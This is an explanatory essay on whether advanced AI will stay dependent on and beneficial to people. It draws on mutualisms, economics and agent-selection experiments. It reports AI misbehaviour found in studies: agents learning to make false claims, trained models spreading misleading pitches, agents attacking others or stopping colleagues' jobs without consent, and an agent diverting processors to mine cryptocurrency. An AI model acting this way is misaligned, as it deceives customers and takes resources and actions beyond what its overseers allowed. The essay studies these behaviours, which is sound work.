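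Losing the partner altogether seems to be extremely rare. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes the first known example, *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animals' digestive tracts and whose genome contained no sign of mitochondrial proteins. Mitochondria normally help to make iron–sulphur clusters, which many proteins need, but *Iron–sulfur clusters* explains that this microbe uses a system known from bacteria instead. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirmed the loss in three related species and traced it back about 100 million years. The case supports Mohseni's claim that a substitute can make a partner dispensable. Its rarity suggests that some partners are very hard to replace, though engineers, unlike evolution, look for substitutes on purpose.

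Working horses are a closer historical comparison. The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 but only 3.1 million in 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had replaced most of them (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). The population had grown by 23% between 1900 and 1915, so growth was no sign that horses would stay necessary. Between 1940 and 1950, it fell by more than six million.

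The horse population later recovered to about 9.2 million in 2003, according to a survey for the American Horse Council Foundation, although the survey used a different method from the earlier counts and asked only about horses. People now kept horses mostly for recreation and company. In Mohseni's terms, care had replaced exchange, and far fewer horses benefited from care than had from exchange. The comparison is weak evidence about selection, since tractors didn't spread by harming horses. Horses also couldn't own the tractors, vote or buy anything, and people who can do these things may fare better.

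Clover provides a more direct test of what happens when one partner finds a substitute. The plant feeds carbon to soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules (small growths) on its roots and supply it with nitrogen. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, studied plots in Michigan that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years. They grew clover in pots with bacteria from either these plots or unfertilised ones, and added no nitrogen.

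Clover's preferred partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil. A genetic marker for poor partners was more than 28 times as common in nodules that formed with bacteria from that soil. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost benefit to good bacteria becoming rarer and half to those bacteria becoming worse partners. This fits both models' prediction that substitutes weaken cooperation. Similarly, if AI no longer needed people, fewer people might benefit from it, and those who did might benefit less.

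Pea plants can sanction their bacteria without precise information. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave peas pairs of bacterial strains that differed in how much nitrogen they produced. The plants sanctioned poor root nodules, which ended up with fewer nitrogen-producing cells and smaller bacteria. They sanctioned a mediocre strain only if a better one was available.

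When a nodule contained both a good and a bad strain, the peas punished the whole nodule, so the bad strain didn't escape. People could similarly judge a model family by its overall record instead of inspecting every instance. If they restored each family in proportion to how often its instances had helped, Lo and Zhao's growth formula would stay the same. But as with peas, the outcome would depend on the alternatives, and people will probably restore a mediocre AI system if every system on offer is mediocre.

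*Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* points out that cheats and cooperators can coexist in nature for very long periods, even though theory predicts that a partnership will collapse when cheats get the benefits while giving up less. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* notes that some plant lineages have even lost partnerships with root fungi and later regained them. So a model in which one side takes over completely may exaggerate how unstable cooperation is.

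Other evidence counts against the idea that failures make AI more helpful. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes an experiment with bacteria that depended on each other for nutrients. Under severe stress, the partnership broke down, and the bacteria survived better by becoming self-reliant. A company whose AI service fails may likewise buy backup generators and automate repairs. In Lo and Zhao's model, the AI no longer has a reason to help people once backups become the cheaper protection.

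### Measuring AI's dependence

Researchers disagree about how close AI is to managing without people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes tracking progress towards an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She considers such a population plausible within 5 to 10 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate the obstacles, including robots' limited skills and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks AI may never become fully self-sufficient.

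In the November models, people could lose their protection before AI is fully self-sufficient. In the examples above, Mohseni's condition fails once AI can produce 90% of its output alone, and the insurance reason for helping people fails once AI's capacity to repair itself reaches 20% of human capacity. Measurements therefore have to track how self-sufficient AI has become, not just whether it could run without any human workers.

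The share of costs that goes to human labour is a poor measure of how much AI depends on people. If AI can run nine of the ten stages in making a chip but nobody can automate the tenth, AI can't make chips without people, however little they earn. A better test would trace everything needed to replace a server, from mining and power supply to chipmaking and installation, and measure how much each stage could keep producing without human work. Power companies and data centres could run short exercises in which staff stand by but don't intervene. For stages where that is too dangerous or expensive, researchers could count the tasks that no machine has yet done reliably.

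AI could seem independent of people in a short test and still need them in the long run. Suppose a tenth of working servers fail each year and AI can't replace any of them. It would keep about 99% of its computing power after a month without people, but only about 35% after ten years. People would have to withhold their help for years to use this dependence as leverage, though, and they may depend on AI for food or medicine in the meantime.

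For Lo and Zhao's thresholds, operators would instead have to log each failure that hit many copies at once, how much service returned without human work, and which systems people restored first. Auditors could later check whether those systems had been more useful than the others. Lo and Zhao know of no series of failures that fits their definition, so even the shock probability p is a guess.

A company could test Mohseni's selection assumption by offering randomly chosen customers versions of the same agent that give away different amounts of their resources. The assumption would hold in that market if the less generous versions gained users or computing power over many rounds of copying, but it would fail, at least while people were the ones paying, if customers moved to the more generous versions.

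Evidence that AI needs people would not show that people benefit from being needed. Researchers would also have to track what the necessary workers and suppliers earn, and how much land, energy and other resources it takes to give everyone their pre-AI standard of living. If AI couldn't run without its technicians but their pay kept falling, it would probably be because they were competing with each other for the work. If AI-run factories and power stations replaced a whole generation of servers without any human labour, technicians could no longer bargain by threatening to stop work.

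## Do people stay in charge as owners, customers and voters?

Even if people could no longer get much by threatening to stop work, they would still own firms, buy goods and elect governments. Alexander thought that people should be the ultimate shareholders of every company, since they put up the original money. On that view, production has to serve people in the end, however many machines are involved. Jan Kulveit and colleagues dispute this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people's other sources of power depend partly on the economy's need for human work and would weaken as that need declined.

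### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in most of what they do, from office work and management to art and companionship. Their argument doesn't depend on any AI system plotting against people.

People would lose wage income first. Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages end up close to the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. If a computer can do an hour of someone's work for $2, employers have little reason to pay that person more than that. Wages have historically made up 60 to 80% of income in rich countries, so unless other income replaced them, most households would have far less to spend and firms would have less reason to cater to those households.

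Governments would also need their citizens less. A state that lives on taxes from workers, and needs people as soldiers and officials, has a practical reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. That reason weakens if automated firms pay the taxes and AI systems do the administration. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar point about society as a whole. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.)

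If people lose influence as owners, customers and voters, each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages have less money to spend on campaigns and lawyers. A government that depends on automated firms for revenue is likely to pass laws that suit them, which speeds up automation. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, and may persuade them that handing over decisions is sensible. By the time most voters want to reverse these changes, they may have few ways left to influence decisions.

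### A smaller share of a much larger economy

People's share of the economy can fall a long way while they get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 75 and the rest is reinvested. If output then grows to 10,000 units and reinvestment rises to 90% of it, people consume only 10% of output, but that is 1,000 units, about 13 times as much as before.

If reinvestment jumped to 90% overnight, consumption would at first fall from 75 units to 10. Output would have to grow 7.5-fold before consumption recovered, which would take about 21 years at 10% annual growth. A gradual rise in reinvestment could avoid that drop.

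These totals don't show who gets the goods. Suppose people who own no shares originally received 20 of the 75 units, all from wages. They could keep their old standard of living on 2% of the new consumption, or 0.2% of output. But if their wages have fallen to almost nothing and nobody makes up the difference, they end up far poorer than before, even though the economy is 100 times as large.

Many people are in roughly that position. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stock in 2022. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorer half of Americans hold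 about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

Trammell and Patel expect these gaps to widen after full automation. Today, extra capital tends to earn less and make workers more valuable, because a worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so this limit on inequality would disappear, and whoever saved most and invested best would pull further ahead. Small investors might also miss the fastest growth, since private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

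### How owners could lose their position

The blogger Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that even people who own capital could lose their position, and compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force, because much of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people had built. Today's investors could similarly own a broad range of existing companies but miss the new ones that account for most of the growth.

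Beren's main mechanism is leakage, in which the original owners lose part of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth. If they lose even 1% of their share each round, it halves in 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents keep less than half each round, and even if they kept half, their share would fall below 1% in seven rounds. Whether this makes them poorer depends on growth. If the economy doubles each round while their share halves, their wealth stays the same, and if they lose less than half, they get richer. Beren expects most people's living standards to rise during this period, even as their influence shrinks.

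The comparison is imperfect because the landowners lost out to other people, so humanity's share of wealth didn't fall. For that share to fall this time, the newcomers would have to be AI systems that keep what they earn. Tom Davidson, a researcher who replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), sees no competitive pressure for that. An owner can let an AI system run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. AI advisers could also find the promising new companies that Beren expects investors to miss.

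In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Most shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, yet the companies generally still work for their benefit. A co-author of the paper thought the safeguard concerning AI rights would fail first. That is a more specific claim than a general drift away from people, and it would be easier to observe.

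Owners could also keep their shares but lose control of the companies. Investors already know much less than managers, and Beren expects that gap to grow when the managers are AI systems that think faster and coordinate better. Kulveit compares such owners to the British king, who can't decide how to spend the taxes that officials still collect in his name. But British monarchs lost their power partly because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

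One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that AI systems might deserve to inherit control over the future, as children do. On that view, a gradual, peaceful fall in humanity's share isn't necessarily bad, though leaving people who depend on their share worse off in absolute terms would still be hard to defend.

### What voters could still do

In the example above, a tax of 0.2% of output would keep everyone without shares at their old standard of living. Davidson thinks governments could tax the earnings of AI systems at more than 50%. Kulveit replies that people would then depend more heavily on the state. Davidson points out that they already depend on it, since property is worth nothing unless someone enforces ownership. But workers who lose their savings today can still earn a wage, which isn't an option for people who live entirely on dividends or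 state payments.

Even a generous government may not be able to help everyone. Poor countries have been catching up partly by combining imported machinery with cheap labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. A country with few automated firms would have little to tax, and its citizens can't vote in the countries where those firms are.

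In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but finds it hard to believe that everyone would, including the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. Much like Shulman, Davidson argues that aligned AI systems would warn those few dozen people, who could then agree to stop it. Davidson guesses that a world in which AI does what people intend but they all lose power anyway is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

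This is a strong objection to the claim that competition would disempower every human, but a weak one to the claim that it would disempower most of them. For someone with no income and no effective vote, it may not matter much whether a few dozen billionaires and officials are in charge or no human is.

Davidson also tries to construct the best case for total disempowerment. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several power blocs, and firms gain an advantage by using AI systems that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. People adopt beliefs that justify this, for example that an AI system which wants to make paperclips is entitled to make them. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they lose influence. Selection acts on people and their beliefs, and no AI system needs to want to rule. But the scenario requires that the less aligned systems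 are more profitable, and that AI researchers fail to fix them over many years, even with extensive help from AI.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in gradual scenarios like Kulveit's, every reaction makes the problem worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies have strikes, protest movements and sudden changes of mood. People also respond to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a belief that AI is about to make workers powerless could cause a political upheaval before AI is able to make them powerless.

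Jedlička gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but opposition can lose. A strike achieves little when machines do the work. Elections matter only if officials, soldiers and police carry out the result. If AI systems do those jobs, someone has to decide whom they obey. Kulveit thinks both obvious answers are risky. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, and if they are loyal to the institution, the people nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it does. A state would be in a much better position if it settled this while it still needed human staff.

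### AI systems that earn and spend

So far every buyer has been a person or a company that people own. Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that economists who model a world with very advanced AI take this for granted, along with secure property rights. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption. The 1,000 units of consumption in the earlier example might then include very little that people eat, wear or enjoy.

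Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises work on this possibility by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Korinek's framework treats people and intelligent machines alike, as suppliers of labour that use scarce resources, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's scenarios, rich people use technology to make themselves superhumanly intelligent, and in the other, autonomous machines form their own economy. In both, the more productive group earns more and buys a growing share of scarce resources, until most ordinary people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

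People can become poorer without losing any income if machines bid up the price of things they need. Suppose someone lives on $30,000 a year from shares and spends $3,000 of it on energy, directly or through the price of food. If machines with rapidly growing incomes bid the price of energy up tenfold, the same amount of energy would take the whole $30,000. The person would be safe if their income rose as fast as the price, for example because they owned shares in power companies.

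Korinek sees an early form of such agents in companies like Google and Facebook, which spend heavily on computing power to improve themselves. The comparison is too loose, because companies buy servers to make money for shareholders, and much of that money comes from advertisers trying to reach human buyers. An AI system would be a buyer in its own right only if it could keep its earnings and spend them on its own goals.

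Machines with their own money might also simply have no reason to trade with people. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model agents, human or artificial, that pass a fixed amount of money around. Each agent always spends the same fractions of its money on its own products and on other agents', and wants the greatest benefit per round in the long run. With two agents, A's long-run benefit is

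[q / (p + q)] × [pb + (1 − p)a]

A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products, and B spends a fraction q of its money on A's. A gets a benefit of a from each dollar it spends on its own products and b from each dollar it spends on B's. The first bracket is A's eventual share of all the money.

Suppose B spends everything on A's products, so q is 1. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of a. If A buys everything from B, it holds only half the money and gets b/2. A therefore does better by buying from B only if B's products are more than twice as good per dollar as its own. An agent that ignored where its money went would buy from B if B's products were even slightly better than its own.

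Cai and colleagues then add two powerful AI agents and two weaker human ones, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either human. The AI agents therefore never buy from the humans, so any money the humans spent on the AI agents would not come back. A human who spent 10% of their money this way each round would have about a tenth of the original amount left after 22 rounds. In equilibrium, the humans trade only with each other and gain nothing from the AI agents.

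The humans can still make everything they made before, so this isn't a loss. It would be a loss only if the AI agents also took land, energy or other things the humans needed, a possibility the model leaves out.

The result also depends on some restrictive assumptions. The benefit per dollar is fixed, so people can't attract AI customers by cutting their prices. In a real market they could, though the price might be too low to live on. The humans own no part of the AI agents. If they held shares that paid dividends, the money they spent on AI services could return to them, and they could go on buying. The model is therefore better read as an illustration of why ownership would matter so much once human work was no longer useful to machines than as a forecast about superintelligence.

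### Laws that bind both sides

If AI systems became owners, one option would be to bring them under the same law as everyone else. Mohseni describes two proposals of this kind. In 2009 Robin Hanson argued that whether all parties accept the same law matters more than whether machines share our values. People could then retire and live on the income from what they own. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that AI systems and people could trade repeatedly to the benefit of both. An AI system with property has something to lose if the law breaks down. But Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans".

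Mohseni replies that law needs an enforcer. Suppose an AI system could raise its output by 20% by seizing what people own, but would lose the 5% it gains from trading with them. Deterring it would then take a penalty of more than 15%, or more than 20% if it no longer needs people. By then, people may be unable to impose such a penalty themselves. The enforcer would have to be another AI system or a restraint built into the first one, and either way people would again be relying on alignment. Mohseni accepts that, with growth, supporting people would take only a small share of resources, but points out that this alone gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to do it.

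These proposals are also in tension with the other safeguards. Rights for AI systems might make them more willing to cooperate, but would also create the independent owners and buyers that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Beren instead recommends preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. Davidson is less worried about AI earnings, because competition among copies would leave AI workers barely able to pay for their computing, as in Bostrom's scenario of copied minds. Most of the income would then go to whoever owned the computers. But even very small savings could matter over time if some AI systems used them to buy their own computers.

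As of December 2026, no country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. An AI system can still control money, because anyone or anything with the key to a Bitcoin wallet can spend what is in it. It can also run a company that legally belongs to people. Signs that people are losing control would therefore include money that no person can recover or redirect, as well as changes in the law.

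### AI companies that finance each other

AI companies already do a lot of business with one another, which can look like an early version of Critch's production web. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and can report it as sales. But if the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has paid that $4 billion to workers, power companies and other suppliers. In return it has shares in the developer, which are worth something only if the developer eventually earns money from somebody else.

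Borrowing adds to the need for outside revenue. If cloud companies borrowed $300 billion at 5%, for example, they would owe $15 billion a year in interest alone. Their share prices would also depend on AI eventually delivering the profits investors expected. A closed loop of the kind Alexander imagined would not have this weakness, because its members would owe nothing to outsiders.

Circular financing can still keep firms growing for some time without enough paying customers, as long as investors expect the customers to arrive. If they don't, the money runs out. Revenue from households, or from businesses that sell to households, would tie the AI companies more closely to what people want. But if the revenue came from automated firms that had their own money and no human owners, the growth could continue without people's spending.

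## What experiments with competing AI agents have selected for

Investors' money can keep AI firms growing, but it doesn't determine which kinds of AI system those firms end up running. Researchers can study which kinds spread by setting up a varied population of systems and copying the successful ones. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in the simulated arithmetic market described earlier. Competition quickly changed how their agents behaved, including in a way nobody was paying for, but the agents couldn't acquire resources. Most experiments that do let agents take resources leave out selection.

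### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran all their agents on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each population started with twenty variations on a short instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The token market, described earlier, paid 100 units for any answer and charged one unit per token. The accuracy market paid the same and charged nothing for tokens, but a wrong answer cost 500 units.

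To replace a bankrupt agent, the experimenters had the model rewrite the prompt of one of the five agents with the highest profit per round. They asked it only to vary the prompt and didn't mention the payment rule. In the neutral version, which had no selection, they replaced two agents each round. They ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
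|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral version | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. In the accuracy market, an agent must be right 80% of the time to break even. At 37%, it loses an average of 215 units a round, which uses up its opening balance of 1,000 in about five rounds. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, so the last-round average of 160 still meant a loss of 60 units a round. Token use would probably have kept falling if the experiment had continued.

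The changes were easy to see in the wording of the prompts. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". All the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten token-market runs, but in none of the runs of the neutral version.

Accuracy rose in the neutral version too, by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs this could be chance, but the model may also tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. Selection might therefore not explain all of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, although accuracy did end up significantly higher there than in the neutral version. The token market provides the clearest evidence of selection, because token use and accuracy both fell there while they drifted upwards in the neutral version.

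### A trait that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nobody paid specifically for wrong answers. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore also selected for wrong ones. The agents couldn't have planned this because they had no information about the payment rule.

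This supports the worry that competition can make AI systems worse for customers without any system wanting anything. But the customer in this market was unusually careless, and paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. If the experimenters had charged for tokens and also fined errors, then going by the final averages, an accurate agent would have paid about 473 units each round (443 for tokens and about 30 in fines), and a terse agent would have paid 610 (160 for tokens and 450 in fines). Accuracy would have been the cheaper strategy, so the collapse depends on nobody checking the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such a mixed market, and point out that in some real markets buyers can't check the work or don't bother.

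The token market selected for thrift, which points away from resource-seeking. Even when tokens were free, token use didn't rise significantly more than in the neutral version. But neither market tested resource-seeking itself, because agents could spend tokens only on the current problem. They couldn't store computing power, buy more of it or use their balances to grow.

### Other experiments that copy the winners

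*Self-Replicating Language Models* describes a population of 100 tiny models, each with the same compute budget for its own training and its offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. One mutation increased the compute needed for training by about 19%, but it spread through the population under selection because it raised the number of exact copies from 2 out of 24 to 12 out of 21.

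When the experimenter bred a single line of models for low compute use as well as accurate copying, the compute needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. In another line, where compute use had no effect on success, an early mutation doubled the compute per copy in most of the models tested. Evidently, waste can arise without being selected for, as long as nothing selects against it. None of these models could take compute from another's budget, so the experiment shows how selection affects efficiency but not whether it favours taking more compute.

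In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents can accumulate money. They bid for the right to carry out the next step of a task, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. The system copies rich agents with changes and removes bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of restricted agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but the average run reached only 43.9%. The same model working alone without restrictions scored 51.9%.

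In this small economy, AI agents traded mostly with each other, and selection made the economy more useful. Money entered only through newcomers' starting balances and rewards for doing the task, while every agent paid rent. A group of agents that traded without solving anything would therefore have eventually run out of money. By contrast, the companies in Critch's production web can supply one another with everything they need.

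*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to selecting for resource-seeking. The researchers asked three language models to write strategies for several games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. A simulated population of 512 users then played these strategies against each other, and users tended to copy the model and instructions of someone who had earned more.

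In one game, players harvest a shared resource that grows back, such as a forest. A greedy player takes twice as much per round as a restrained one. If everyone shows restraint, the forest recovers fully each time. One greedy player leaves the forest at 84% of its full size at the start of the next round in a group of four, but at 99% in a group of 64, so in the larger group that player loses almost nothing by taking extra.

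After 2,000 generations, 56% of users in groups of four had public-spirited assistants, and welfare was 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, only 19% of users had such assistants, and welfare was 15% of the way. Users selected the assistants throughout, each copying what seemed to work, but most ended up worse off than if everyone had held back. Hen breeders run into the same problem when they select the most productive individual birds.

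The result is good evidence that selection can favour taking too much from a shared supply. It is weaker evidence about a lasting tendency to seek resources, because the assistants' only task was to harvest. The players also couldn't communicate, identify each other or punish anyone, all of which people do to protect real forests and fisheries.

### Agents that change without being copied

A population of agents can become more deceptive because the deceptive ones get copied, or because each agent learns to deceive. Preventing agents from rewriting their own instructions would stop them from learning to deceive in that way, but it wouldn't stop a firm from copying its most deceptive agent.

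*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents learn from competition. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client, also played by a language model, chose between them without seeing what they could really do. After one session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Across six models that had no instructions about deception, the share of contracts won rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 36–64% to 48–78%.

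Competition made deception more frequent, but the agents were already lying in at least 84% of sessions before they adapted. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace once all agents use it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no agent was removed or copied. Testing it would require putting a few honest agents into a population of liars and seeing whether the honest ones spread.

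El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two versions of a message, twenty simulated people chose between them, and training strengthened whatever had produced the winner. Harmful content increased in most cases, though often from a low base. In one model, misleading sales pitches rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, a relative increase of 57%. Disinformation in that model's social media posts nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but in the other model's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

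People preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. This shows that the training worked on people too, but not that they benefited, because a better pitch doesn't improve the product. Both versions of each pitch came from the same model, so the result shows one system learning, not displacing another. Selection could spread whatever the training had produced if sellers then dropped models that sold less.

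### Agents that compete for scarce supplies

Some experiments give agents a reason to take resources. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a grid without telling them to survive. The agents used up energy and died if they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

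In the harshest test, two agents had 20 units of energy each and no other energy was available. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. The reported rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. Adding one sentence that described the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. A tendency this sensitive to wording may not persist across tasks.

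The agents reproduced, but they all got the same instructions, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. In a separate test with plenty of energy, most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while some built up larger reserves first. If offspring had inherited the tendency to save, selection might well have worked against it, because agents that reproduce early get a head start. Hoarding would have been more useful if food had sometimes run out.

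In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs overnight, and the agents shared a token budget too small for everyone. On average, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times. Claude Opus 5 never did.

Selection could act on these large differences if a company copied agents according to their results. Sessions with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total than sessions of the same scenario without it. A manager who looked only at total output might therefore keep the agents that override other people's jobs. Paliskara and colleagues didn't copy any agents, so they didn't test this. They found that adding a team lead to the Claude teams improved results at every team size, which suggests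 that a manager could get more output without relying on interference.

### Documented cases outside these experiments

In at least one documented case, an AI agent took computing power for a purpose unrelated to its task. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on building an agent model called ROME, says the agent diverted processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which it had not been told to do and did not need to do for its task. This happened during development, not in a finished product. Willis and colleagues mention deployed AI crawlers that knocked small code-hosting websites offline, but those crawlers were doing their job of collecting data.

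Incidents like the one with ROME show that resource-seeking behaviour can arise, so selection might have something to act on, but they don't show that the behaviour spreads. The developers' security monitoring detected ROME's mining, and if they then trained the behaviour out, it wasn't passed on. A growing number of incidents wouldn't be enough evidence either. If 10 out of 1,000 agents divert computing power one year and 100 out of 10,000 do so the next, the number of cases has risen tenfold but the proportion is still 1%. Evidence of selection would have to show that agents which take extra resources are copied more than others doing the same work, and that the copies inherit the behaviour.

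The Spore.fun project has tried something closer to open competition. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) presents it as an evolution experiment with AI agents on blockchains. Under the rules described in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can have two offspring once the market value of its digital tokens reaches a threshold, and the token holders vote on the offspring's traits. Agents need to attract money to reproduce, but people still supply the money and help design the next generation. Success also depends on what investors expect, so agents that are good at publicity might spread as easily as agents that do useful work.

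### The missing experiment

Each of these studies lacks something needed to test whether selection favours resource-seeking at people's expense.

| Study | Copies successful variants | Agents can take or keep extra resources | Measures effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Self-Replicating Language Models* | Yes | No | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes | Money only | No |
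| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within a game | Simulated users only |
| Ying and colleagues | No | No | No |
| El and Zou | No | No | Preferences only |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Offspring, but no inherited differences | Yes | No |
| Paliskara and colleagues | No | Yes | Simulated users only |

A better experiment would combine all three features. Agents with inherited prompts would work for paying human customers and could spend their earnings on computing power, copies of themselves or services from other agents. Researchers have already built many of the parts. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent with network access, a means of payment and a budget that works like a metabolism. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated agents that have no set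 reward and evolve through reproduction.

To measure resource-seeking, the experimenters would regularly take copies of the agents out of the market and give them all the same jobs. Each job would need a known amount of computing power, and the agents could acquire more if they tried. Comparing how much extra each generation acquired would show whether later generations had inherited a stronger tendency to acquire resources or had just been in richer circumstances.

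The market rules should vary. If spare computing power costs money and earns nothing, thrifty agents will probably win, as they did in the token market. If agents can rent it out at a profit, acquisitive ones have an obvious advantage, and the effect on customers is the more interesting result. Some markets should let agents copy themselves whenever they can afford it, while others should require a person's approval. Each market would also need a neutral version with random copying.

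Customers should have real money at stake and jobs with checkable results, such as finding a cheaper insurance policy. They should also be free to switch agents or do without one. The experimenters would compare these customers with people whose agents never evolve and people who have no agent. How much customers have left after paying would show whether they lose in absolute terms, and the share of computing power that goes to their jobs would show whether they lose in relative terms.

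The experiment would have to be larger and longer than Pilgrim and colleagues' market. By the replicator rule, a variant that starts as one agent in 20 needs an advantage of about 12.5% a round to make up half the population after 25 rounds. Luck also matters a lot in such a small group. Even in the neutral version, the most successful founder's descendants made up 32% of the final population on average. With 200 agents and 100 rounds, a variant that started with two agents would need an advantage of just under 5% to reach half the population. At ten minutes a round, 100 customers would spend about 1,700 hours in total, which is expensive but feasible.

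If acquisitive agents spread no faster than in the neutral version, selection doesn't favour resource-seeking in that kind of market. If they spread and customers do better than people without agents, resource-seeking doesn't harm customers there. It would be worrying if acquisitive agents spread while customers ended up with less than they would have had without any agents. The experimenters could then make the agents' spending harder to see, to test Ely and Szentes's prediction that small hidden biases will spread.

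Agents that can buy computing power and copy themselves should not have access to the outside world during such a test. *Self-Replicating Language Models* used a sandbox that had no network connection and kept each model out of the others' files. The proposed experiment would need similar isolation and a simulated shop that could sell only a fixed amount of computing power.

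## Would an expanding AI economy take the land, energy and air people need?

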